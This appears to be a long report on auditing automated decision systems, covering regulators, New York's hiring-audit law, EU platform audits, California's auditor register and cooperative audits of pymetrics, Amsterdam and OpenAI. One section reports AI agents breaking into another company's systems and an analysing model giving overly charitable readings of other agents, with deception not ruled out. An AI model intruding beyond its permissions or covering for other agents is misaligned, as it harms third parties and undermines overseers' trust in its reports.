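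### Regulators and public audit offices

A regulator is in the best position of any auditor to check the explanation a person was given against the model itself. It can demand records, ask staff why they made a choice, and order a company to change its system. New York's financial regulator used such powers in the Apple Card inquiry to obtain the bank's reasons for decisions about individual customers. In Europe, authorities and courts can see trade secrets that an applicant can't.

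Public audit offices examine government systems, and they answer to a parliament or a council instead of the agency they inspect. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies against a list of basic requirements, and only three met them all. The Court published its findings, so people affected by an algorithm could at least learn that an agency had weak control over its software.

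Many regulators lack the money and technical staff to carry out audits, and an authority that waits for complaints will receive few if people don't know that software was used to judge them. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) also argues that a state body isn't genuinely independent when it audits software the state itself runs. A benefits agency and its inspector may answer to the same minister and share an interest in cutting fraud. Audit offices are less exposed to this problem than ordinary regulators, but they usually can't order an agency to change anything.

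### Researchers, journalists and campaigners

Independent auditors pick their own questions. Obermeyer and colleagues asked whether the health algorithm should be predicting costs at all. A company that commissions an audit of how accurately its model predicts costs is unlikely to ask that. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Peggy Xu, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho argued that policymakers had neglected this kind of independent scrutiny. They looked at auditing in finance, health and environmental regulation, and concluded that calling for audits would not be enough to produce accountability. Accountability also depends on details such as who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see and what happens after the audit.

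Publicity can push companies to improve their systems even when the auditor has no legal power. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published error rates for software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guessed people's sex from photographs. All three did worst on darker-skinned women. When Raji and Buolamwini tested the companies again that August, their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't named, misclassified 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women. The named companies might have improved anyway, since this wasn't an experiment, but the timing of their improvement and the gap between them and the other two make publicity a likely cause.

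Such successes may be unusual. In *AI Auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (2024), Abeba Birhane and colleagues compared audits by academics, journalists, campaigners, regulators, law firms and consultants, and found that only some led to the accountability they were meant to produce. Even a statistically excellent audit can change nothing if nobody with power over the system has to respond to it.

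Outside auditors also have trouble getting access. A scientist who wants to study a welfare model often depends on the agency's goodwill, and Hartmann and colleagues observe that the agency may offer only documents. Outsiders have also faced legal risk. American researchers used to fear prosecution under a federal hacking law if they broke a website's terms of service, for example by creating fake accounts. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, a federal judge ruled that merely breaking a consumer site's terms is not a crime under that law. The German Marshall Fund thinks researchers and journalists may need more protection than this.

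These auditors are best at explaining patterns across many people, and they explain them to the public. They can occasionally explain an individual case, as reporters did for Pepita Ceelie in Rotterdam, but only if they have the model or something close to it.

### The people affected

People affected by a system's decisions often know where to look. Uber drivers noticed that their pay no longer tracked passengers' fares, and Twitter users spotted the cropping fault before the company reported on it. People affected are also the only group in this list with a strong personal interest in having their own case explained, whereas a researcher may be content with an average across many cases.

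In 2022 Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini published *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a survey of the field. They identified 438 people and 189 organisations doing algorithmic audits or closely related work, received 152 responses to a questionnaire and interviewed ten leading practitioners. They recommended that the people a system is most likely to harm take a direct part in auditing it. They also recommended that organisations tell people when an algorithm is used to make decisions about them, because people can't report problems with a system they don't know about.

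Terzis and colleagues point out that the EU's Digital Services Act invites large online platforms to engage with affected groups when they assess the risks of their services. But an invitation is weak, and a company can consult people without letting them decide what to test.

Affected people can't replace the other auditors. Each person sees only her own result, and those who volunteer may have had worse experiences than those who don't. Auditing also takes time, which people fighting a benefits decision or looking for work may not have. Affected people are more useful for choosing the audit's questions and judging whether they can use the answers.

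### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 tested contracted auditing in practice. Since July 2023, employers in the city may not use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must post a summary of the results on their websites. They must also notify candidates at least ten business days before using a tool and say which qualifications and characteristics it will assess.

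The law requires an "independent" auditor. The city's rules exclude anyone who helped to develop, sell or use the tool, works for the employer or the supplier, or has a significant financial interest in either. But the employer or the supplier may pay a firm for the audit, so most of these audits are contracted.

The main calculation, also used in the four-fifths rule, divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If the software passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75.

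The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Hispanic women. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law requires no figures for age or disability, so the required test would have missed iTutorGroup's rejection of applicants over 55.

The law also does not set a pass mark. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.75, or 0.4, and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination would still apply. The ratio might not describe that employer's own applicants, because the rules allow audits that pool records from several employers. And comparing rates does not show why they differ.

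Lucas Wright and colleagues examined how many employers appeared to comply. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The study couldn't establish that over 95% of these employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if it substantially helps or replaces human judgment. The city's rules define this narrowly, as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or letting it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer decides whether its use of a tool fits this definition and doesn't have to publish the decision. A missing audit might therefore mean that the employer uses no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't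 tell which it is.

An employer with a poor audit result also has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to them, so the 18 published audits may well show better results than the unpublished ones.

Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners about the same law for *Auditing Work* (2024). They concluded that it had failed to create an effective auditing system. Lobbying had helped narrow the definition of a covered tool until most companies could avoid the law. Auditors struggled to get data from software suppliers and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The researchers also questioned the law's basic assumption that publishing figures would be enough to stop employers from using biased tools.

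The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied on complaints and received two in two years. The city's telephone hotline may have kept that number low, since it misdirected three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls about these tools. The Department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

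Despite these failures, contracted firms may be able to audit hiring software properly. The city asked them for only a few ratios and gave them little control over the data, and the same auditors might do much better under a stricter law. But the arrangement let the auditee make the important choices, including whether to have an audit. A rejected applicant could learn at most how the tool had treated people of her sex and race on average.

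### Yearly audits of online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act is stricter. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an outside audit every year. Because the requirement depends on size, a platform can't decide for itself that it is exempt, the way a New York employer can.

The auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services connected with the matters under audit in the previous 12 months, and must agree not to sell it any for 12 months afterwards. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. If the auditor's opinion is not wholly positive, the platform has a month to adopt a plan that responds to the recommendations, and must justify rejecting any of them. The platform must then publish the report, though it may remove confidential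 material.

An audit can satisfy all these rules and still examine little. The platform first assesses the risks of its own service, including those from its algorithms. The German Marshall Fund objected that the Act only requires auditors to verify that the platform did this and that its remedies fit its own findings, not to assess the risks themselves. If a platform never considered whether its software removes posts in one dialect too often, an auditor could still confirm that the platform had dealt with every risk on its list. Later rules from the European Commission require a "reasonable level of assurance", which should discourage the most superficial checks. But Terzis and colleagues note that the Act leaves platforms a lot of freedom in how they assess an algorithm.

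In one respect, these audits come closer to individual explanations than New York's do. The Act requires platforms to tell users why they removed a post or suspended an account and whether software made the decision, and the yearly audit covers this duty. An auditor could take a sample of decisions and compare the reasons the platform gave users with what its system recorded.

The Act also lets approved independent researchers request a large platform's data to study the risks the platform creates, so the paid auditor isn't the only outsider who can examine it. The EU's AI Act, which covers decisions such as loans and hiring, has no equivalent. For most high-risk systems under that act, the supplier checks its own product before sale, which amounts to an internal audit. An academic may therefore find it easier to study why a platform promotes certain videos than why a bank refuses loans to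 certain people. Hartmann and colleagues consider the lack of access a serious gap and want researchers and civil society to have access to data and models, at least for high-risk systems.

### California's register of auditors

California has started with the auditors rather than the AI systems they assess. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), one creates a framework for organisations that assess AI and the other creates a state register of auditors.

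The register comes from Assembly Bill 1405. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state has until 1 January 2029 to set it up. From that date, nobody may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. An auditor can't take on an audit if a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the independence and reporting rules, presumably because their own profession already regulates them.

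The bill's restrictions on auditors working for the companies they audit weakened as it went through the legislature. Earlier versions barred auditors from taking a job with the auditee for 12 months after an audit. The final digest mentions a ban only while the auditor is taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a bank after auditing it therefore has some reason to be lenient.

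Senate Bill 813 lets the state designate certain auditors as "independent verification organizations", which must show expertise in assessing the risks of AI. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria. The auditee may pay a designated organisation at market rates, provided that neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. This definition of "independent" includes contracted firms, as New York's does.

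The law doesn't make an audit a condition of developing or using AI in California, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A company that has an audit gets a modest legal benefit. If somebody sues it over harm from its system, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. That is much better for a claimant than Gryz and Rojszczak's certification scheme, under which a court would presume that a certified system had decided correctly.

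According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a June 2026 draft would have created a commission to publish a minimum standard for complying with state law and a more demanding standard for safety. The enacted text omits the commission and both standards. California will therefore have rules about who may audit before it has settled what many audits should test. The lack of clear standards is one of the main causes of audit-washing.

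As they stand, the two laws do little to help explain automated decisions. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that both define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The auditor gives its report to the audited company, and the digest mentions no duty to publish it. However, California's privacy rules will soon require many businesses to explain automated decisions on request, and a covered audit could check whether a business has a working process for doing so.

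SB 813 defines an AI auditor as someone who audits on behalf of a third party, so the definition seems to exclude a newspaper or university that tests a system on its own initiative. This is fortunate, because a registration fee and a list of conditions would further hinder the auditors who already have the least access.

Opinions on the laws partly reflect commercial interests. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws and warned of rules unique to California. OpenAI supported both. BABL AI, a firm that sells audits, backed the register, and its chief executive testified at a hearing on the bill. Registration would probably make these firms' audits more credible and might keep out cheaper rivals.

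Audits may become compulsory. In July 2026 Illinois passed a law that requires the biggest developers of advanced AI to have an outside audit every year. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that California's laws were a first step and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, with standards for the controls to follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors may therefore be in place before the standards they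 need are written. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding.

In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) complains that the accord doesn't say who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. In one of Desai's examples, a firm helps a developer design its safety controls and then reports favourably on them. In another, the audit leaves out the major risks, and customers mistake its limited findings for approval of the whole system, a complaint also made about HireVue.

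Avani Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells AI assurance, as *Schellman CEO* discloses. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) makes a similar appeal. This commentary is associated with Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, which also sells audits, and it says openly that a credible market would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. Rules on qualifications would benefit both businesses, but they would also fill a real gap, and campaigners with nothing to sell have asked for much the same thing. The commercial interest is a better reason for suspicion when an established firm proposes exactly which qualifications newcomers should need than when it calls for rules in general.

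Anthropic, which will have to hire an auditor, published its own definition of independence in June 2026. The evaluator would have no financial interest in the developer, and its reviewers would have no major conflicts of interest. The evaluator would also be largely free to publish its concerns, apart from confidential information. This would prevent a repeat of HireVue's nondisclosure agreement. The summary of the definition in the Assembly committee's analysis doesn't specify whether a large yearly fee counts as a financial interest.

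These audits concern the safety of powerful general-purpose models. An employer might use one to sort CVs. Someone would have to audit the employer to find out how its instructions and the model together affected a particular applicant, because an audit of the developer's safeguards is unlikely to reveal this.

### One auditor or several?

Each kind of auditor is good at a different part of the explanation, and tends to give it to a different audience:

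| Auditor | What it can best explain | Who usually hears |
|---|---|---|
| Internal staff | Why the company built the system this way | Managers |
| Contracted firm | Whether the system meets an agreed standard | The client, and the public if the law or client allows |
| Regulator | One person's decision, and whether it was lawful | The regulator and the company |
| Public audit office | How well an agency controls its software | Parliament and the public |
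| Researchers and journalists | How the system treats different groups | The public |
| Affected people | What happened to them, and what needs explaining | One another, and anyone they ask for help |

This is the main argument for dividing the work. At the bank, internal auditors could record why the developers chose to predict missed payments, and a contracted firm could check approval rates every year. A university team could run tests the bank hadn't prepared for. If an applicant disputed a refusal, the regulator could rerun her file on the actual model. Hartmann and colleagues similarly want a system that combines compliance checks with independent investigation of the harm companies cause, because compliance checks seldom cover harms that the rules left out.

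Investigations of Local Law 144 offer some evidence for this view. Wright's students could count the missing audits but couldn't say why they were missing. Groves and colleagues learned from practitioners how employers were avoiding the law, and the Comptroller could compare the city's reviews with its own. None of these investigations would have found all of this alone. Ben Wagner and co-authors propose adding an "auditing intermediary", independent of both the government and the auditee, which could handle sensitive data and apply the same methods to every company.

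Having several auditors can leave nobody in charge. Terzis and colleagues warn that as more bodies take part, responsibility spreads out, standards start to differ and accountability becomes diluted. The auditors may also be less independent of one another than they look. If the contracted firm, the regulator and the researchers all work from records that the bank selected, three favourable reports provide little more evidence than one. Each extra audit also costs money, which the largest companies can most easily afford, and Desai concedes that an expensive process could shut out smaller developers.

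Under New York's law, the employer decided whether the law applied, the auditor calculated the ratios it was hired to calculate, and the city waited for complaints. None of them had to tell a rejected applicant why the software had scored her as it did. Adding another auditor wouldn't have changed that unless the law had required one of them to explain the score.

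## What do researchers, developers and regulators need in order to cooperate?

An outside auditor can learn far more about a system if its owner helps, but each side has reasons to hold back. Researchers fear lawsuits and vetoes on what they publish. Developers fear leaks, and findings that a claimant could use in court. Regulators fear depending on the companies they supervise. A hiring company, a city and an AI developer have each given outsiders access on terms that eased some of these fears, though none had to fix what the outsiders found.

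### What each side is afraid of

A company can stop a researcher who studies its system without permission, even without winning a lawsuit. Zaccour and colleagues cite AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research group that stopped investigating Instagram under pressure from Meta. A researcher who asks permission avoids that risk but may have to sign a contract that lets the company decide what she can publish.

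A developer that shows its code to an auditor risks revealing its methods to a competitor. The audit, like an internal one, also creates evidence that a rejected applicant could use in court.

Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* that public authorities have less expertise and computing power than the organisations they oversee. Industry representatives can withhold what they know and use that advantage to obtain weaker standards. For example, a regulator that needs a bank's engineers to interpret the bank's model will find it hard to notice what the engineers leave out.

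### pymetrics: a paid audit with a public contract

pymetrics screens job applicants with twelve short psychological games. To build a model for an employer, it has 50 to 100 of the employer's best workers play the games, then looks for applicants who play similarly. The company promised that every model it released would pass the four-fifths rule on a reference group of past players, and in 2020 it paid Northeastern University to check.

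Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, published in 2021, call this a "cooperative audit". They agreed on five questions with the company:

- Does the code run the fairness test as the company describes it?
- Do the models use race or sex as an input?
- Could an employer get a biased model past the test by supplying corrupted data?
- Could a careless or dishonest employee release an unfair model?
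- Do assumptions in preparing the data make the test misleading?

They also agreed not to question some things, including the choice of the four-fifths rule. For an applicant rejected because of how she played a game, the main question might be whether the games measure anything relevant to the job. The auditors didn't examine this, which they said was beyond their competence as computer scientists.

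The auditors got internal documents, source code, and the records of seven completed projects, along with the data from one of them. They worked on a virtual machine that pymetrics provided, so the code never left the company's control. They kept their tests secret from the company, even when they needed its help to run the code.

pymetrics passed. When the auditors fed the system corrupted data, they couldn't produce a biased model that the test missed. They did find that nothing in the software stopped an employee from uploading an untested model. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second employee, which the auditors thought reasonable.

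Data from real applicants suggest how much the agreed scope left out. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4 million applications screened by one vendor's algorithms. The data came from pymetrics and cover 2018 to 2022, according to Stanford University (2026). About 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% from Asian applicants went to positions with adverse impact, the American legal term for a selection process that substantially disadvantages a group.

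This doesn't prove the audit wrong. Some of the applications are older than the audit, and Wilson and colleagues checked only the test pymetrics ran before releasing a model. They warned that the reference group might not resemble the people who apply for a particular job. pymetrics said it repeated the test on real applicants every year, but the auditors didn't examine that process. Someone who read only that pymetrics had "passed" wouldn't have known about these limits.

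### Amsterdam: a city that opened its files

Amsterdam spent years developing Smart Check, a model for picking out welfare applications that deserved investigation. The city tried it on live applications in 2023 and dropped it the same year. In June 2025 Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published an account of the experiment, written with the city's cooperation.

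The city let outside reviewers examine the Smart Check model and its code. Because privacy law protects applicants' records, the reviewers worked mainly from totals for each group. An early version of the model had wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. The developers corrected this by changing the weights of the training cases, but in the live trial the model made more mistakes against Dutch nationals and women.

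The explanation of why Amsterdam's well-meant project failed was useful, and few organisations would have volunteered it. But the city had already abandoned the model, so it would not have to change anything in response to the reporters' findings. A city whose budget depends on a working fraud model might be less open.

### OpenAI: six days on the company's premises

In 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company let in three outside investigators, two from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the terms they worked under in unusual detail, although the investigation didn't concern decisions about people.

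OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had recommended for such cases, and OpenAI added the seventh. METR had also recommended asking whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern and how it had arisen in training. Those two questions were out of scope, as were OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.

The investigators' access improved as the work went on. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in what they had seen, and the number of agent transcripts rose from about 285 to about 1,300. They also interviewed nine of OpenAI's researchers. They couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers.

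OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but it agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms. The report opens by stating whether OpenAI removed anything important without an explanation in the text. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version.

The law didn't require any of this, and OpenAI controlled how far the investigation went. Goyal and colleagues note that the break-in didn't trigger California's reporting rules for advanced AI developers, which cover only a narrow class of critical incidents.

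### The terms compared

| | pymetrics | Amsterdam | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Five agreed questions about one fairness test | The reporters' choice | Seven agreed questions about the agents' behaviour |
| Access | Code, documents and one project's data | Model, code and group totals | Transcripts, messages and interviews, but no queries to the main model |
| Payment | $104,465 to the university | None from the city | No fee, but about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models |
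| Right to publish | Yes, after 30 days' notice and without the company's secrets | Yes | Yes, without non-public information that OpenAI removed |
| Duty to fix faults | None | None, and the city had already dropped the model | None |

All three organisations chose to cooperate, and each probably had something to gain. pymetrics could show the result to customers, Amsterdam could show it was open about a project it had ended, and OpenAI needed a credible account of a public embarrassment. The same terms might not suit a company that expects to fail an audit.

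### Records that reach back to the supplier

Auditors can't explain a decision if nobody kept records of how it was made. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) draw on English administrative law, under which courts review how officials reached a decision as well as the decision itself. They argue that organisations should keep records at every stage, from commissioning a system and choosing its training data to making individual decisions and following up their effects.

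Companies sometimes hide this information deliberately. Cobbe and colleagues also describe "unwitting opacity", in which the people who build or run a system don't think to write down what an investigator will later need. The bank's managers may have had a sensible reason for predicting missed payments, discussed it in a meeting and never recorded it. Two years later, an auditor can't tell whether they considered anything else.

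An organisation that keeps everything can overwhelm a reviewer with material, on purpose or by accident. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want organisations to decide in advance who may need to review a decision and what they will need. For example, a court reviewing one refusal needs the applicant's data and the rule that applied that day, while a regulator looking for discrimination needs thousands of outcomes.

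The harder problem is that the records often belong to somebody else. A bank may buy its score from one company and run it on a second company's software, which relies on a third company's general-purpose model. Piernot observes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026) that the organisation that must explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence it needs. It may log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the instructions, the documents the service looked up or the threshold that applied.

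A change to the invented scoring rule shows why the version matters. Suppose the bank buys the rule from a supplier. It refused the applicant in spring, when each late payment cost eight points and she scored 20. In autumn the supplier cuts the deduction to three. An auditor who now runs her old file gets

30 + (3 × 2) − (3 × 2) = 30

which is enough for a loan. Without a dated record of the change, the auditor can't tell whether the bank broke its own rule in spring or the supplier has since rewritten it. Testing the current model more thoroughly wouldn't help.

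Secrecy can also stop an explanation from reaching the person affected by a decision. Cobbe and colleagues cite an Australian applicant who couldn't find out how an automated system had calculated a rent subsidy, because the system belonged to an outside company and intellectual property law protected it. That company, rather than the agency responsible for the decision, had the explanation.

The best time for an agency or bank to secure a supplier's cooperation with auditors is before it buys the system, when it can still refuse to sign. It can require the supplier to announce changes, answer an auditor's questions, and keep each version for as long as someone might challenge a decision made with it. A small bank may not have the bargaining power to demand this of a large technology company. Article 25 of the EU's AI Act will help a little by requiring written agreements under which component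 suppliers give the maker of a high-risk system the information it needs. But that duty has been postponed to December 2027, and it benefits the system's maker more directly than the bank that uses the system.

### Protection for the auditor

An auditor without a contract needs some other right to test the system. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) examines audits from outside, mainly under French law, and concludes that unless the law or the platform has granted a right to audit, the auditor risks prosecution whatever the audit finds.

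One classification divides audits into two types, named after the "bobby", a British police constable, and Sherlock Holmes. A "Bobby" audit checks whether a system follows a precise rule, as a constable checks parked cars. If a travel site claims to list flights from cheapest to most expensive, a single flight listed above a cheaper one disproves the claim. A "Sherlock" audit investigates how the system works in general, usually by collecting many of its answers and fitting a surrogate model to them.

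Bobby audits are easier to use in court because they produce evidence of a specific violation, but they may rely on real people's data. An auditor who tests a job-matching service with CVs found online may breach privacy law, and a judge could refuse to consider the results. Sherlock audits can avoid that problem by using invented data, but a court will probably give the results little weight because they describe an imitation of the system. Le Merrer and colleagues think Sherlock audits are more useful to whistleblowers.

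The audits that investigate a system's reasoning most broadly produce the weakest legal evidence, which is a problem for anyone who wants explanations. An auditor who plans to go to court could use a surrogate model to find a suspicious pattern, then confirm it with a simple paired query to the real system.

Contracts protect invited auditors fairly well. The agreement between pymetrics and Northeastern University capped the university's liability to the company at its fee of $104,465. Uninvited auditors need a safe harbour, which is a promise or a law that protects people who follow certain rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to promise not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith, and not to suspend their accounts.

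A company can withdraw a voluntary promise, or argue that an unwelcome researcher didn't act in good faith. It also can't waive other people's rights, so the auditor with the borrowed CVs would still be in trouble. A law could deal with both problems, though legislators would have to define good-faith research tightly enough to exclude data thieves.

### Article 40 and the right to data

Researchers need access to data as well as protection from lawsuits. Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, they can obtain non-public data from very large platforms by applying to a national regulator instead of relying on the company's goodwill.

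The procedure addresses each side's fears. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure, and publish their results free of charge. Their project must concern the risks that platforms pose to society in the EU or the measures against them. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing them would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose another way to provide what the researchers need, and the regulator makes the decision.

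The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since 2023, but the detailed rules for researchers' access to non-public data only took effect on 29 October 2025. Until then, most disputes concerned public data, such as posts anyone can see, which Article 40 covers separately. In October 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made access to public data too burdensome. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. Platforms that resist sharing public posts will presumably resist more strongly when researchers ask how their ranking systems work.

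Researchers need good data as much as they need the right to access it. According to Zaccour and colleagues, platforms should anonymise personal data under the Act, or at least replace names with codes, unless that would make the research impossible. Nobody has yet established which privacy methods satisfy data protection law and still leave an audit reliable. Zaccour and colleagues also warn that an organisation can hand over poor data, take credit for its openness and keep a disparity hidden. A regulator that approves a request should therefore check that researchers can answer their question with the data provided.

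A similar procedure could work for banks, employers and welfare agencies, with a financial or employment regulator deciding on requests. But these organisations are often much smaller, and their data are more sensitive than most social media posts.

### Keeping secrets without a veto

Developers have a fair claim to keep some details private, such as a formula. It is hard to write a confidentiality clause that protects those details without also letting developers suppress audit findings.

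The pymetrics contract is a good model. The university had to send the company any planned publication 30 days in advance. The company could ask the university to remove proprietary information, which the contract defined, and could delay publication by up to another 30 days to apply for a patent. The company couldn't edit the text or restrict the results in any other way. If the auditors found a fault, the company could use the 30 days to start fixing it and have its efforts described in the publication. The auditors took this idea from computer security, where researchers commonly warn a company about a flaw before they tell the public.

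The university also had to delete the company's data within 24 hours of the project's end. Christo Wilson, who led the audit, signed an agreement not to work for a competitor. That agreement, the contract, the budget and a lightly redacted final report are public on his page, *Algorithm Audits*, so readers who doubt the audit can at least check what the auditors had promised.

OpenAI had a broader power to make cuts because "non-public information" can cover almost anything inside a company. In their opening statement, the investigators told readers whether anything important had been cut, though not always what it was. An arrangement for a bank could go further by sending disputed cuts to a regulator, much as the GDPR sends disputed trade secrets to an authority or a court.

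Thirty days may be too long to stay silent about a fault that is deadly or does harm quickly. If the bank's model were wrongly refusing hundreds of people a week, the delay would protect the bank but harm those people. A contract could set a shorter period for cases where people are losing loans or benefits.

### Who pays?

Wilson and colleagues worried about both taking and refusing money from pymetrics. If only unpaid audits counted as independent, only people with other income could do them, and graduate students would do much of the work for nothing. As a compromise, pymetrics paid the university a research grant in three instalments, all before the researchers delivered their findings, so the company couldn't withhold payment if it disliked the result.

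That removes one bad incentive, but an auditor who hopes for more such grants still has a reason to please the funder. Three years later BABL AI audited the same company's software for New York City's hiring law. Its report, *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023), includes an assurance that the fee was unrelated to the verdict. The assurance is useful, but it doesn't cover future work, which could still depend on the verdict.

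METR takes no payment for independent assessments, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth nearly four times the pymetrics fee. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the evidence, even though copies of that model made up about 5% of the agents involved in the break-in. They found errors in its analysis and overly charitable interpretations of other agents' behaviour. They saw no sign of deliberate deception, but they couldn't rule it out.

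Auditors can bargain for computing power, access and data, but a public fund could supply the computing power without the conflict this bargaining creates. The fund could also pay for audits of organisations that would never commission one. Mökander and colleagues add that auditing costs may fall hardest on small companies, which is a reason to share them.

### Standards that don't do all the choosing

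An audit needs something to test against. Wilson and colleagues say they succeeded in large part because pymetrics had already written down its practices in a form that outsiders could check, and because American employment regulators had supplied the four-fifths rule. Agreed standards also make it harder for a company to choose an easy test. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, a review of early hiring audits, concluded that auditing wouldn't produce accountability by itself and recommended specific standards with regulators to enforce them.

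But the standard also limits what an auditor finds. pymetrics was interested in testing combinations of race and sex, such as Black women, but the regulators' rules didn't recognise these groups. If the company chose a less accurate model to meet a standard the law didn't require, it might face a legal challenge, so everyone agreed to leave the groups out. New York's law later required figures for combined groups. A regulator can therefore make a useful test legally safe for a company by requiring it.

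No common standard existed for investigating an incident like OpenAI's, so the investigators and the company negotiated one in a few days. The questions they dropped might have been the most useful to other developers. A standard set beforehand would at least have required OpenAI to explain why it wanted them dropped.

### A duty to answer

None of the three investigations obliged anyone to act. OpenAI planned its own measures to prevent another break-in. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how the outside assessment informed the company's analysis and how other advisers helped identify changes. The investigators had no mandate to judge whether those changes would work. Obermeyer and colleagues' unpaid work with the health algorithm's manufacturer shows that a willing company can do much better, but applicants can't count on companies to cooperate.

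Companies may accept a duty to respond to their auditors more easily than a duty to obey them, because it is the weaker duty. The bank could be required to give its auditor the kind of reply that large platforms already have to give after their yearly audits. The auditor would then test the changed system.

The reply should also cover past decisions. If an auditor finds that a bank's model has been counting some late payments twice, correcting the model helps future applicants, but people the bank has already refused need it to find their files, score them again and tell them the result.

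### What cooperation can't remove

Mökander and colleagues reviewed 122 articles and reports and listed constraints on audits of automated decisions. They focused on ethical audits, which go beyond checking legal compliance, but most of the constraints apply to any audit.

| Type | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Conceptual | People disagree about ethical principles. Values conflict. A complex system's wider effects are hard to measure. Simplified explanations lose information. |
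| Technical | Complex systems are hard to interpret. Audits can expose private data. Developers change software faster than fixed checks can follow. A system may behave differently in a test than in real use. |
| Economic and social | Audits may burden some industries or groups more than others. Ethical demands compete with incentives to innovate. Auditees may cheat. Automated systems challenge ideas of human dignity. Audits may reinforce existing power. |
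| Organisational and institutional | It is unclear who audits whom. Auditors may lack access or information. Technology crosses national borders. |

Better terms would help most with access and private data, and good records would help auditors keep up with changing software. Neither would settle which definition of fairness the bank should satisfy. Cooperation can also make cheating easier, because the company knows an audit is coming. Mökander and colleagues mention Volkswagen, whose cars could detect when they were undergoing an emissions test. The pymetrics auditors guarded against this by hiding their tests, but they still had to assume in good faith that the company had given them its real code.

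### Does cooperation compromise the auditor?

In the traditional discrimination test, the landlord doesn't know he is being tested. Critics of cooperative audits can argue that needing a company's permission, and having friendly working relations with it, will lead an auditor to ask gentler questions. Four of the pymetrics paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics. According to the paper, they contributed to its background, design and discussion but didn't write or alter the audit's methods or results.

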